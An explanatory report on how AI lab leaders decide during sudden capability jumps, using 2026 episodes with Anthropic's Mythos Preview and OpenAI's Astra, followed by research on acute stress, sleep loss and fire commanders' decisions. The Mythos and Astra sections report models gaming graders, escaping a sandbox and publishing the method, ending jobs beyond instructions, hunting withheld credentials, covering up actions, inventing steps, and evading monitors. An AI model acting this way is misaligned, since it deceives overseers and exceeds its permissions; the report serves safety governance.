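# Preparing AI Lab Decision Makers for Sudden Capability Jumps

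## What a sudden capability jump asks of a lab's decision makers

A capability jump is a rise in what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do that is larger or comes earlier than its developers had planned for. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models, expect every new model to improve on the last one, and they base their security, testing and release dates on a guess at how much. In a jump, that guess is badly wrong. For example, staff might expect a model that helps programmers find bugs and get one that can break into well-defended software by itself. A few people at the lab must then choose whether to pause work on the model, restrict who can use it, tell a government or the public, or carry on. They may have minutes, a day or some weeks to decide.

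Firefighters, military commanders, surgeons and emergency physicians have been making decisions under time pressure and with incomplete information for much longer than AI lab leaders have. Psychologists have spent decades studying how they do it and which kinds of training help. Most advice on preparing lab leaders has to come from that research. How well it applies depends on what decisions at a lab are like. Two episodes from 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, left unusually detailed public records of such decisions.

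### Why a jump is hard to recognise

Labs learn what a model can do mostly by running evaluations, which are scored sets of tasks. The leading labs have published frontier safety frameworks, policies that set out the safeguards required at each level of capability. In principle, decision makers only have to run the evaluations, see which level the model has reached, and apply the safeguards for that level.

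Tests seldom settle whether a model has reached a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats any one-time test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompting or surrounding software may draw out more later. OpenAI uses some tests to rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but does not take a high score on them as showing that it has. It makes the final decision through a "holistic judgment" of all the available evidence, including how sound the tests were.

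Anthropic met a different difficulty with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it developed in early 2026. The company used to give each new model a set of research tasks, on the reasoning that a model that failed them could not be speeding up AI research much. Mythos Preview, like the models just before it, beat the top human thresholds on all of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, says the tasks therefore no longer showed how far off the danger was. Staff turned to less rigorous evidence. They plotted an index built from hundreds of benchmarks against time, fitted one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, and compared the slopes. The later slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where they put the break. They also asked 18 colleagues whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. One thought it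 already could, and four gave even odds that it could after three months' work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the respondents, but it did not do so. The company concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

Scores can also overstate or understate a model's ability. On one Anthropic task, which measured a program's speed, Mythos Preview moved the computation outside the timed section. On another, it found the grader's test data and trained on it. Reviewers caught both cases and threw out the affected runs. They also found a bug in their own set-up that had limited some models to a fifth of the text they should have been able to work with, which could have made a model look weaker than it was. In the first weeks, staff claimed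 that the model had made major research contributions on its own. Follow-up showed that each contribution was real, but smaller or of a different kind than people had first thought.

A jump also weakens the most natural reassurance, that the previous model caused no disaster, so decision makers lose some of their background knowledge when they most want it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) acknowledges that the gap between Mythos Preview and its predecessor was larger than the gap between earlier releases, and that the company was therefore giving past experience less weight.

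Models now write code and run experiments inside the companies that make them, so a lab that keeps using a model while it investigates a capability jump is already exposed to it. But if the lab stops, hardware and staff stand idle, products are delayed, and a competitor may get there first. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force from July, argues that if one developer pauses while others go on without strong protections, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, agrees that a unilateral temporary pause would not be enough, but he told Axios, in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, that governments should therefore stop the creation of such systems at once. Nobody will settle that dispute in the hours after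 a surprising test result, so a lab's leaders have good reason to debate it beforehand.

### Who decides, and what they can do

At Anthropic, subject experts write the risk assessment and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the scaling policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development or release goes ahead. They promptly report the decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose outside trustees elect members of the board. The policy requires explicit approval from the board and the trust only when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that other companies' models pose much the same risk anyway.

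At OpenAI, a cross-functional group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what level and type of safeguards a model needs. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, company leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds that the advisory group reviews one report on capabilities and another on safeguards before it advises whether a model is safe enough to deploy. Company leaders brief the board committee on safety evaluations for major releases, according to *Update on safety and security practices*. The committee's chair is Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and the OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, a US government adviser on AI testing, to the committee.

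At both companies, specialists recommend, executives decide, and the board mostly oversees. That arrangement suits decisions that can wait for a written report, but it is less clear who acts when a decision can't wait.

Leaders have more options than stopping or going ahead. They can hold a model back from the company's own staff, cut its access to the internet, monitor it more closely, order further tests, give it to a few outside users first, warn a government, or publish. The frameworks do not determine all of these choices. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to put Mythos Preview on general sale, based on people's own judgement of the model's hacking ability. The company noted that its scaling policy had not required the decision.

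### Claude Mythos Preview: one day to look before internal use

Early signs during training suggested that Mythos Preview would be very capable. Until then, Anthropic had let employees use new versions of a model as soon as tests run during training looked acceptable. Many employees used them as agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Anthropic worried that a misaligned model, one whose behaviour departs from what its developers intend, might do damage inside the company's systems, so for the first time it held a 24-hour review of the finished version before letting staff use it.

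That day, only a small testing group had the model. People from alignment research (how to make models behave as intended), interpretability (what goes on inside them) and security ran about a dozen short assessments in parallel. One was an automated audit of the model's behaviour, run once as usual and once with its awareness of being tested suppressed. Others examined whether the model could evade safeguards, whether it was deliberately underperforming in tests of dangerous abilities, and how much reasoning it could do without writing anything down. A team replayed a week of real requests from Anthropic's programmers and watched the responses. Security specialists tried to persuade the model to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a model) or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

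Staff then condensed the findings into a single recommendation to proceed, which research leadership reviewed before lifting the block. Testers had found no sign of coherent hidden goals, and the model had refused to help with the thefts even under pressure. But they had also found that the model was better than its predecessor at finishing secret side-tasks without a monitor noticing, and that it sometimes invented steps it had not carried out. Employees got access on 24 February 2026.

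Over the next few weeks, Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions of the model. In one test, a simulated user told the model to try to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It succeeded, and the researcher found out from an unexpected email while out in a park. Without being asked, the model had also posted details of its method on several public websites. When a researcher told another early version to end one evaluation job, it ended every similar job running at the company. Other early versions searched for passwords and access keys that staff had deliberately kept from them.

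Anthropic acknowledged that the review had caught none of the most concerning behaviour, and that it had not known how much risk these versions posed when it first let staff use them. In a later retrospective, it gave several reasons why the review had missed this behaviour. The behaviour came up in very long working sessions, which are hard for automated auditors to imitate. Only a few testers could use the model, so it did not encounter the variety of situations it would meet in ordinary use. The team also had only 24 hours, so it concentrated on the most blatant failures.

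The incidents were also hard to catch because they were rare. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cases of the model covering up what it had done in fewer than one in a million transcripts of coding sessions. To have a 95% chance of seeing one event that happens once in a million sessions, a team must examine about three million of them. Doubling the review to 48 hours would hardly have changed those odds. Monitoring after the decision brought the incidents to light, which is a reason to treat a one-day verdict as provisional.

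Anthropic still judged the exercise worthwhile and said it would repeat it, with dry runs on an earlier version so that the tests work on the day. On 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, it announced that it would give the model only to selected partners, for defensive security work.

### Astra: from an overnight conclusion to a release

OpenAI's episode began in July 2026, when other OpenAI models broke out of a test environment during a hacking evaluation and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could resume.

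Astra, a model still in development, had no part in the attack. But in early August staff spent a few days evaluating it and got surprisingly strong results in programming and cybersecurity. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out Critical capability, the top level in its framework. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

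OpenAI acted because it could not rule out that Astra had the capability. This is a much weaker finding than that Astra did have it, so the people involved did not have to settle the scientific question overnight. OpenAI paused every internal activity with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, extended monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent, and said it would bring in government agencies and outside safety organisations to test it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI also told the White House it planned to delay the release, and that this might be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk.

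At the Critical level, the OpenAI document requires the company to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, and leadership judges what work has to wait until those safeguards exist. This is looser than Forlini's description of the framework as a commitment to pause development at that level.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for its latest models. Its largest planned run was still on hold, as was much of its work with Astra. Safety research moved to the new secure environments first. OpenAI said its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much compute as the work being monitored, and wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research".

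The capability jump doesn't fully explain this response. OpenAI later dated the two-week pause from the Hugging Face incident, but company representatives told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to that incident alone. The accident and the test results came within weeks of each other, and each made the other harder to dismiss. A lab with Astra's scores and no recent accident might have acted more slowly.

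The extra weeks produced better evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but staff worried that the answers might have been in its training data. They built a replacement from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Astra still did far better than OpenAI's previous model, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also watched it break out of a well-defended browser and take full control of a well-defended operating system. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026), making it the first model to reach that level. Closer inspection had confirmed the initial alarm at OpenAI, whereas at Anthropic it had shrunk the early claims about research.

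The company had already restarted its large training run on 28 August. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, four weeks after the overnight conclusion, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the release includes an alignment evaluation required before internal use, much like Anthropic's gate. It also acknowledges that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and sometimes managed to evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers instructed it to do so during sabotage tasks.

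Almost everything public about these decisions comes from the two companies. OpenAI's announcements give the conclusions and the measures, but not who took part in the discussion on the night of 6 August or what they disagreed about. Forlini pointed out in mid-August that it was hard to tell whether the new safeguards were adequate without a full technical account of the July attack.

### Three clocks

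The two episodes contain decisions on three quite different timescales, and people need different preparation for each.

The **minutes clock** applies while a model is doing something. For example, a researcher gets an email that should have been impossible, or evaluation jobs start to disappear across the company. There is no time to gather much new evidence, and whoever is on duty has to act, even though they may be fairly junior. Their choice is mostly between stopping the activity and letting it continue. Under an OpenAI rule from August 2026, for example, staff should pause an activity if they cannot dismiss an alert within 30 minutes.

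On the **day clock**, a group has time to collect and argue about evidence, but only evidence it can get quickly. Mythos Preview's review is the clear example, and OpenAI's overnight conclusion about Astra is another. Many people can work in parallel for a day, though they will be tired by the end. Much depends on how they divide the work and whether whoever condenses a dozen findings into one recommendation keeps the doubts.

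The **weeks clock** covers which safeguards to build, whom to tell, when to resume training and whether to release the model. Anthropic took six weeks from internal use to its announcement, and OpenAI took four weeks from its first conclusion to release. Some of these deadlines are in writing. For example, Anthropic's scaling policy requires it to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater misalignment or automated-research risks than any it has already analysed. Over weeks, people can sleep, consult outsiders and build a better test, but they also feel the drawbacks of the delay every day.

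A lab can face decisions on several timescales at once. In August 2026 OpenAI's leaders were weighing Astra's release over weeks while their staff were ready to respond to alerts within half an hour. Acute stress, the short-term bodily and mental response to a demand that seems to exceed a person's ability to cope, probably matters most for decisions made in minutes and a good deal for those made within a day. Over weeks, commercial pressure and sunk costs are more likely to cause harm, and practice at staying calm will not do much about those.

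### How researchers measure whether training works

Studies of whether a kind of training helps people decide under pressure vary in quality. The most trustworthy single design is the randomised trial, in which researchers assign people by chance to training or to a comparison group. The groups then differ at the start only by luck, so a later difference between them is probably due to the training. If people choose for themselves, keener or calmer people may sign up, and researchers may mistake the effects of those traits for an effect of the training. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into an average, usually giving more weight to the larger ones. The average is more precise than the result of any one study, but pooling weak studies does not correct their flaws.

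Studies use different scales, so researchers convert their results into a common measure, an effect size. The most widespread is d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which is a measure of how much individuals vary around the average:

d = (average of trained group − average of comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

Hedges' g is d with a small correction, because d runs slightly too high in small samples. The correlation r measures how closely two things go together, from −1 through 0 (no straight-line relationship) to 1, and suits questions such as whether people with more practice make fewer errors. By a rough convention from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, a d or g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For r, the corresponding figures are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

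Suppose a lab randomly assigns 20 of its 40 duty officers to a training course and the other 20 to no training, then scores everyone out of 100 on a simulated incident. The trained officers average 70 and the others 64, with a standard deviation of 12 in both groups. The difference is 6 points, so d = 6 ÷ 12 = 0.5. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained officer does better than about 69% of the untrained ones. Correcting for the small sample gives g = 0.49. Expressed as a correlation between training and score, the result is r = 0.24.

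Chance could account for some of that difference, and a confidence interval expresses the resulting uncertainty. A 95% confidence interval is calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in about 95% of repeated studies. For the 40 officers, it runs from about −0.13 to 1.13, so the course might do a great deal of good, none, or even slight harm. With 200 officers in each group and the same averages, the interval would shrink to between 0.30 and 0.70, and the lab could be fairly sure that the course raised scores. It would still not know whether those officers would do better in a real incident, because the trial measured their performance only in a simulated one.

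## What acute stress does to the judgement of people and groups

In experiments, acute stress makes it somewhat harder for people to keep several things in mind and to change their approach. It does not reliably make them reckless or impatient, and the damage is narrower than the popular picture of people panicking or freezing. The average effects are small, though they grow when the task is demanding or the stress severe. A course for duty officers should work on the abilities that stress impairs.

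### The first hour

The stress response starts with an appraisal, a judgement people often make within moments about whether they can cope. Two researchers who read the same alarming test result can therefore react very differently, for example if one has handled such an alert before and the other thinks they may lose their job over it.

When a situation seems threatening, two systems in the body respond at different speeds. The faster one signals the adrenal glands through the nerves, and they release adrenaline. The heart speeds up and the skin sweats within seconds, and both return to normal within minutes of the stressor ending (Doroc, Yadav and Murawski, 2025, *Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity*). In the slower system, hormones carry the signal from the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, to the pituitary gland and then to the adrenal glands,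 which release cortisol. Cortisol frees up stored energy. Its level rises within minutes and stays high for 40 to 60 minutes after the stressor ends.

*The Stress Response Is Adaptive in a Context- and State-Dependent Manner* (Krugers and Joëls, 2025) divides the effects of acute stress on thinking into two phases. For the first 15 minutes or so, people are vigilant and concentrate on whatever seems most important, but they reason less well and fall back on simple strategies and habits. After more than an hour, cortisol's slower effects favour flexible, goal-directed thinking. On this account, a duty officer is least able to interpret an ambiguous alert just after it arrives, and may be better at it than usual once the slower effects set in.

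That timetable is too uncertain for a lab to count on people's judgement recovering on schedule. Krugers and Joëls draw mainly on experiments with male animals. *No changes in triple network engagement following (combined) noradrenergic and glucocorticoid stimulation* reports that artificially stimulating both systems in healthy men did not produce the expected shift between brain networks. In *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas (2016) pooled experiments on people and found that working memory was worse the longer after the start of the stressor it was tested. Cortisol given as a drug had the opposite pattern, harming working memory at first and later improving it. Shields and colleagues suspect that stress also acts through inflammation, which builds up more slowly. The worsening over time after stress faded once they adjusted for study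 quality, so it may not be real either.

### How researchers put people under stress

Many of these findings come from people who have just been through a mock job interview called the Trier Social Stress Test, which Clemens Kirschbaum and colleagues devised in 1993. *The Trier Social Stress Test as a paradigm* (Frisch, Häusser and Mojzisch, 2015) describes the procedure. Participants get three minutes to prepare, argue for five minutes that they are the best candidate for their dream job, then spend another five counting down aloud from a number such as 2023 in steps of 17. Two or three people in white coats watch without smiling or nodding. A camera records everything, and the participants believe that someone will analyse their voices. In about 70–80% of them, cortisol rises to two or three times the level in a calm comparison group.

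The comparison group shows that effort alone does not cause a stress response. Its members stand, talk aloud and do sums for the same length of time, but nobody watches or films them, and almost none of them has one. Encouragement from the judges may not help much. In one experiment, a panel that smiled and leaned forward raised cortisol as much as one that frowned and sighed.

According to *Association of Exercise with Inhibitory Control and Prefrontal Brain Activity*, the strongest cortisol responses usually come from situations that combine pressure to perform, a lack of control and the threat of being judged. An executive who has to explain to a board or a government why the company did or didn't stop a model faces all three. Executives are used to critical audiences, so they may respond less strongly than the students who often take part in these experiments. But a leader who says they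 feel fine may still have a strong cortisol response. *Coping with Stress in Athletes* cites a review in which only about a quarter of studies using the Trier test found a significant correlation between people's cortisol response and how stressed they said they felt. The questioners may be under strain as well. In *Inducing stress, experiencing stress*, Wesarg-Menzel and Engert (2026) collected anecdotes from 46 researchers who had used the test and concluded that it also burdens the people who play the panel.

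### Working memory, flexibility and inhibition

Shields and colleagues combined 51 experiments with 2,486 participants to calculate how far stressed groups differed from unstressed ones in abilities that people need for almost any complicated decision. Negative numbers mean that stress made performance worse.

| Ability | What it involves | Effect size (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
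| Working memory | Keeping information in mind and updating it | −0.20 | −0.33 to −0.06 |
| Cognitive flexibility | Switching to a new rule or way of thinking | −0.30 | −0.58 to −0.02 |
| Cognitive inhibition | Ignoring distractions | −0.21 | −0.38 to −0.04 |
| Response inhibition | Holding back an automatic action | +0.30 | 0.02 to 0.57 |

An effect of −0.20 means that the average stressed person did worse than about 58% of the unstressed people, where 50% would mean no effect. Nobody would notice a difference that small in a colleague. But the effect was −0.30 on tasks that put a heavy load on working memory, and on other tasks it was −0.05, which chance could easily explain. Severe stressors also did more harm than mild ones. Shields and colleagues estimated an effect of −0.52 for high-load tasks in the most carefully controlled studies. Decisions about a capability jump are closer to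 these high-load tasks. In Anthropic's one-day review of Mythos Preview, for instance, someone had to weigh many findings with different caveats against each other.

The estimate for flexibility is important because people have to revise their plans after a jump, but it comes from only six experiments with 280 people.

The improvement in response inhibition is the most surprising result, and psychologists dispute it. In a commentary on the meta-analysis, Dang (2017) argued that Shields and colleagues had assigned several tasks to the wrong kind of inhibition. Shields (2017) replied that the classification followed earlier research, which offered little support for Dang's alternative. The confidence interval also almost reaches zero, so it would be rash to rely on stress to prevent impulsive actions.

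Other experiments suggest why stress hurts some tasks and spares others. In *Acute Stress and Reinforcement Learning* (2019), stress impaired people's use of sophisticated strategies that depend on working memory, but not their use of simpler ones. Krugers and Joëls describe experiments in which people could find a card either by working out its position in the room or by following a cue next to it. Stressed people tended to switch to the cue, and they still found the card. Without the cue, the experimenters might have concluded that stress ruins memory.

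Cues that people rely on can stop being reliable. At a lab, a familiar cue might be that a model failed the usual dangerous-capability test, which is less reassuring if the model has learned to underperform. How strongly stress pushes people towards habits is still uncertain. Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues (2024), in *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting*, mention a recent failed attempt to replicate the shift towards habits.

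### Risk, patience and the options people never look at

*Effects of Stress on Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2016), by Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand, covers tasks that are closer to real decisions than laboratory memory tests are. This meta-analysis of 32 datasets, covering 1,829 people, found that stressed people made slightly worse, riskier and more reward-seeking choices overall (d = 0.17). The effect was larger in tasks where chasing big rewards was a mistake (d = 0.26), and there was none in other tasks (d = 0.01). *Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States* sets out their two possible explanations. Stress may draw people towards large, immediate rewards and make them consider losses less, or it may make them choose unsystematically, without considering all the options.

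*Stress and risk* (Parslow and Rose, 2022) found no such effect. The study put some of its 194 participants through a group version of the Trier test and the others through a calm version, then offered them all a series of choices between two coin-toss gambles. The stressed group was neither more nor less willing to take risks, and a further statistical analysis gave substantial support to the conclusion that stress made no difference.

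Parslow and Rose also listed 16 earlier experiments, some of which found that stress increased risk-taking, some that it reduced it, and some that it made no difference. Parslow and Rose think random mistakes may explain some of the disagreement. Suppose two people have the same taste for risk, but one sometimes picks the safe gamble by accident after switching to the risky one. An experimenter who counts safe choices will conclude that the careless person is more cautious. If stress makes people careless, the experimenter will think it has changed their taste for risk. Researchers acknowledged this problem in only two of the 16 experiments.

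The null result can be reconciled with the meta-analysis. Parslow and Rose had a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.47, but they would probably have missed an effect of 0.17. They would have needed more than 500 people in each group for even an 80% chance of detecting the smaller effect. More importantly, their gambles had no wrong answers, so taking more risk was a matter of preference, and Starcke and Brand had found no effect in tasks where risk-taking did no harm. Stress may make people worse at recognising a bad gamble without increasing their taste for risk.

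The effect of stress on risk taking may also change over time. In *Acute stress alters individual risk taking in a time-dependent manner*, people were less averse to risk immediately after stress and more averse to it 45 minutes after the stressor began. When a gamble could harm somebody else, stressed people also showed less regard for that person. This is worrying for anyone whose decisions put the public at risk, but it comes from a single experiment with lottery games.

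Another common fear is that stressed leaders will grab a quick gain, such as an early launch, and neglect what happens later. Psychologists measure this sort of impatience by offering people a smaller sum now or a larger one later. They usually assume that the value of a delayed reward falls according to

V = A ÷ (1 + kD)

where A is the amount, D the delay and k the person's impatience. For someone with a k of 0.5 per month, €40 in two months is worth 40 ÷ (1 + 0.5 × 2) = €20 today. Forbes and colleagues pooled 11 experiments and found no overall effect of acute stress on such choices (−0.18, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.57 to 0.20). A meta-analysis from 2014 had reported a moderate to large effect, but in most of its studies nobody had induced stress. Many had used questionnaires about people's lives instead, and people with hard lives may simply need the money sooner.

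This is only partly reassuring, because the interval is wide enough to include a moderate effect and participants were told exactly how much they would get and when. *Trait Anxiety Leads to "Better" Performance?*, which studied decisions under uncertainty, found that stressed people neglected long-term rewards. A lab's leaders face a situation more like that one, since nobody can tell them what a decision about a capability jump will yield or when.

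Acute stress can even improve decisions. In *Exposure to acute stress enhances decision-making competence*, Shields, Lam and colleagues (2016) gave 119 students decision problems with defensible right answers. The problems tested, for example, whether students resisted misleading wording and knew the limits of their knowledge. Students who had just been through the Trier test did better than those who hadn't. The problems were fully set out on the page, and the students had no stake in the answers.

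An older experiment is perhaps the most useful for labs. Giora Keinan, in *Decision Making Under Stress* (1987), gave 101 students multiple-choice problems on a computer that tracked which answers they looked at, and threatened some of them with electric shocks. The threatened students more often chose an answer before looking at all the alternatives, and they searched less systematically. It made no difference whether they could control the threat. Keinan set no time limit, so a shortage of time can't explain the result. How students searched was related to whether they got the answer right.

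The same thing could happen at a lab. If the first person to speak asks whether to pause the model or carry on, a stressed group may argue about those two options and never consider cutting the model's internet access or limiting it to a few testers. Keinan's students skipped some of the possible answers even with all of them in view, while lab leaders usually have to think of the options themselves.

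### What happens to surgeons

Surgeons are experts who face real emergencies, so their performance is a better guide to how stress affects skilled professionals than students' choices between lotteries. *The effects of stress on surgical performance* (Tam, Bateman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 19 studies, 15 of them in simulators. In most of the simulator studies, stress made technical work worse: people took longer, moved their instruments less efficiently and made more errors. In a simulated bleeding crisis, novices who reported more stress took longer to find and control the bleeding. Three studies found no overall decline, but two of them used only different music or a change in room temperature, which may not have been stressful enough.

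The evidence on judgement and teamwork is thinner. Of three simulator studies that measured these skills, one found worse teamwork among people who reported more stress, one found no overall difference, and one found no decline during a crisis that its organisers thought might have been too mild. Among 15 surgeons observed in real operations, those under more stress were less aware of the situation and made worse decisions, but difficult operations could have caused both the stress and the low scores. No study showed that a surgeon's stress harmed patients. Many participants were medical students, and the largest study had only 53 people. The review therefore makes a strong case that stress disturbs skilled manual work, but a weaker one that it disturbs the kind of decision a lab's leaders make.

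### The claim that a moderate amount of stress is best

Managers often hear that performance rises with arousal up to some ideal point and then falls. This inverted U is called the Yerkes–Dodson law, and *Stress and substance use disorders*, for example, still likens the stress response to it.

In the original experiment, published in 1908, Robert Yerkes and John Dodson trained mice to enter a white box instead of a black one by giving them electric shocks for mistakes. When the boxes were easy to tell apart, stronger shocks made the mice learn faster. When the difference was harder to see, a medium shock worked best. They used only a few mice at each strength of shock, and measured neither arousal nor performance under pressure. In *Yerkes-Dodson: A Law for All Seasons* (1994), Karl Halvor Teigen traced how later psychologists restated the result, replacing shocks with arousal, motivation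 or anxiety, and learning with performance in general.

The curve is also hard to disprove, because anyone who does better under stress can be said to have been below their ideal point, and anyone who does worse to have been above it. Shields and colleagues found that working memory got steadily worse as stressors became more severe, although they tested for a straight line and could have missed a hump. Some stress may well help with some tasks, but a lab can't use the curve to predict how much stress will help, or whom.

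### Groups under threat

Labs rarely leave important decisions to one person. A group has more working memory than any of its members, and one member may notice an option the others missed. These advantages protect a lab only if people keep sharing what they know.

Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton argued in *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981) that threats tend to make individuals, groups and whole organisations more rigid. They take in less information, because they rely on fewer sources and on what they already believe. They also concentrate control, so that fewer and more senior people decide and everyone else follows established procedure. Staw and colleagues thought this could help against a familiar threat, when a well-practised response from the top may be what is needed, but that if the situation had changed in some basic way, the organisation would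 carry out the wrong response more efficiently.

A capability jump is mostly the second sort of threat. If the threat-rigidity thesis is right, a lab's leaders would consult fewer people just when they most needed to hear from the junior researcher who had seen a strange transcript. But Staw and colleagues based the thesis on earlier research into subjects as different as anxious individuals and failing companies, and did not test it in an experiment of their own. Organisations in trouble sometimes make drastic changes instead of becoming more rigid. William Ocasio tried to reconcile the two patterns in *The Enactment of Economic Adversity* (1995). Labs also have a good reason to keep some groups small, because details of a dangerous capability can leak.

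Psychologists already knew that stress narrows an individual's attention. In *Does Stress Lead to a Loss of Team Perspective?* (1999), James Driskell, Eduardo Salas and Joan Johnston tested whether it also narrows people's sense of being in a team. They had teams work on a decision task under normal or stressful conditions. Under stress, members thought less about the team and more about their own part in the task, and the teams with less of a shared perspective performed worse.

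This is harder to notice than open conflict. For example, a security specialist may check thoroughly whether a model can steal its own weights, but never mention a strange log entry that would have alarmed the person studying deception. Each person's report would look fine by itself. However, the experiment used temporary teams and an artificial task, so people who have worked together for years may be less affected by stress.

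### Decisions that take days

Stress hormones return to normal in an hour or two, and most of the important decisions in 2026 took a day or several weeks, which somewhat limits how much acute stress matters for lab leaders. People often also use "stress" to mean time pressure, sleep loss or prolonged workload, which are different from acute stress. Time pressure is a shortage of time for the task, and a calm person can experience it too. Sleep loss and prolonged workload impair judgement over days and weeks, whether or not anyone is alarmed.

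Doroc and colleagues tried to separate stress from time pressure. They gave 42 people, mostly students, problems such as deciding whether any selection from eight items, each with a weight and a value, weighs no more than 80 kilograms and is worth at least $158. Participants had up to 40 seconds for each problem. Everyone did 72 problems after the Trier test and another 72 on a different day after a calm version of the test.

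The main analysis covered the 27 people whose cortisol had clearly risen. When they used all 40 seconds, a cortisol response one standard deviation larger went with a 4.5 percentage point drop in accuracy. When they answered sooner, the drop was only 0.7 points, which could easily have been chance. The harm was greatest when a workable selection did exist, because stressed people who ran out of time were more likely to answer that there was none. Doroc and colleagues decided to compare answers that used the full time with earlier ones only after looking at the data, and people don't run out of time at random, so the result needs to be replicated. If it holds, acute stress is most dangerous when decisions must be made within minutes.

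Acute stress can still affect decisions that take a day, because it can recur. A team might get a bad test result in the morning, take a call from a government official in the afternoon, and defend its recommendation to the chief executive in the evening. That last task is much like the Trier test. But by then lack of sleep may be the larger problem.

For *One Night of Sleep Loss Impairs Innovative Thinking and Flexible Decision Making* (1999), Yvonne Harrison and James Horne had ten trained and motivated people play a realistic marketing game that required them to revise their plans as new information came in. They played it once with normal sleep and once without any. After 32 to 36 hours awake, they could still read and reason about complicated written material as well as before, but their play collapsed. They stuck to strategies that had stopped working and had great difficulty grasping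 that the situation had changed.

Ten people is a very small sample, but a much larger body of evidence fits part of the pattern. Julian Lim and David Dinges, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables* (2010), combined 70 articles and found that sleep loss greatly increased lapses of simple attention (g = −0.78), while its effect on accuracy in reasoning tasks was small and not statistically significant (g = −0.13). Someone who has been up all night may sound coherent in a meeting but have missed a line in the test report, or be relying on an outdated understanding of the model.

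Fatigue builds up over weeks. Tam and colleagues cite a review in which surgeons who reported burnout had 2.5 times the risk of making medical errors, although errors may also contribute to burnout. The evidence on short nights is better. In *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness* (2003), Hans Van Dongen and colleagues limited some of their 48 volunteers to six hours in bed a night for two weeks. By the end, these volunteers did as badly on some tests as people who had gone without sleep for a night or more. They rated themselves only slightly sleepy and were largely unaware of how much their performance had declined, so a lab can't rely on tired people to say when they need relief.

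## How experienced commanders decide, and when experience misleads them

Stress tends to push people towards familiar responses, and an expert's familiar response is often a good one. A fire commander with twenty years' service can make a good decision in seconds, without comparing alternatives, because they have seen many similar fires. Lab leaders have seen few or no capability jumps, so they need to know which of their own quick judgements they can trust as much.

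### Recognition-primed decisions

In 1985 the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues began asking American fire officers how they made decisions at a fire. They expected officers short of time to compare two options instead of many. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 officers with an average of 23 years' experience. Each officer described a difficult incident from beginning to end. The interviewers then rebuilt the timeline and asked about every point where the officer could have acted differently. The 32 incidents, nearly all fires, contained 156 of these decision points.

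At 127 of the 156 decision points (81%), the fire officers recognised the situation as typical of a kind they knew, and so knew what to do. Only three of these cases involved a particular memory. In one, a commander saw a billboard near the roof of a burning building, remembered another billboard that had fallen, and had the crowd moved back. In the rest, the officers relied on a general picture formed from hundreds of earlier fires. They compared options at 18 of the other decision points and had to invent a response at the remaining 11. They made 132 of the 156 decisions in under a minute, and seldom felt that they had made a decision.

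Klein and colleagues called this a recognition-primed decision, in which the commander matches a situation to a familiar pattern and mentally tests the first workable action. The model now has three variants. In a simple match, both the situation and the response are obvious, and the commander just acts. One officer walking around a burning factory saw flames coming through a wall and had his crew turn their hoses on them without finishing his inspection.

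If the situation is puzzling, the commander has to diagnose it first. An officer sprayed water on the apparent source of a house fire, but the water had little effect, and the house was strangely hot and quiet. He ordered his crew out, and within a minute the floor collapsed because the fire was in the basement. He attributed his decision to a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues thought he had noticed that the heat, the noise and the effect of the water did not fit together as they usually do.

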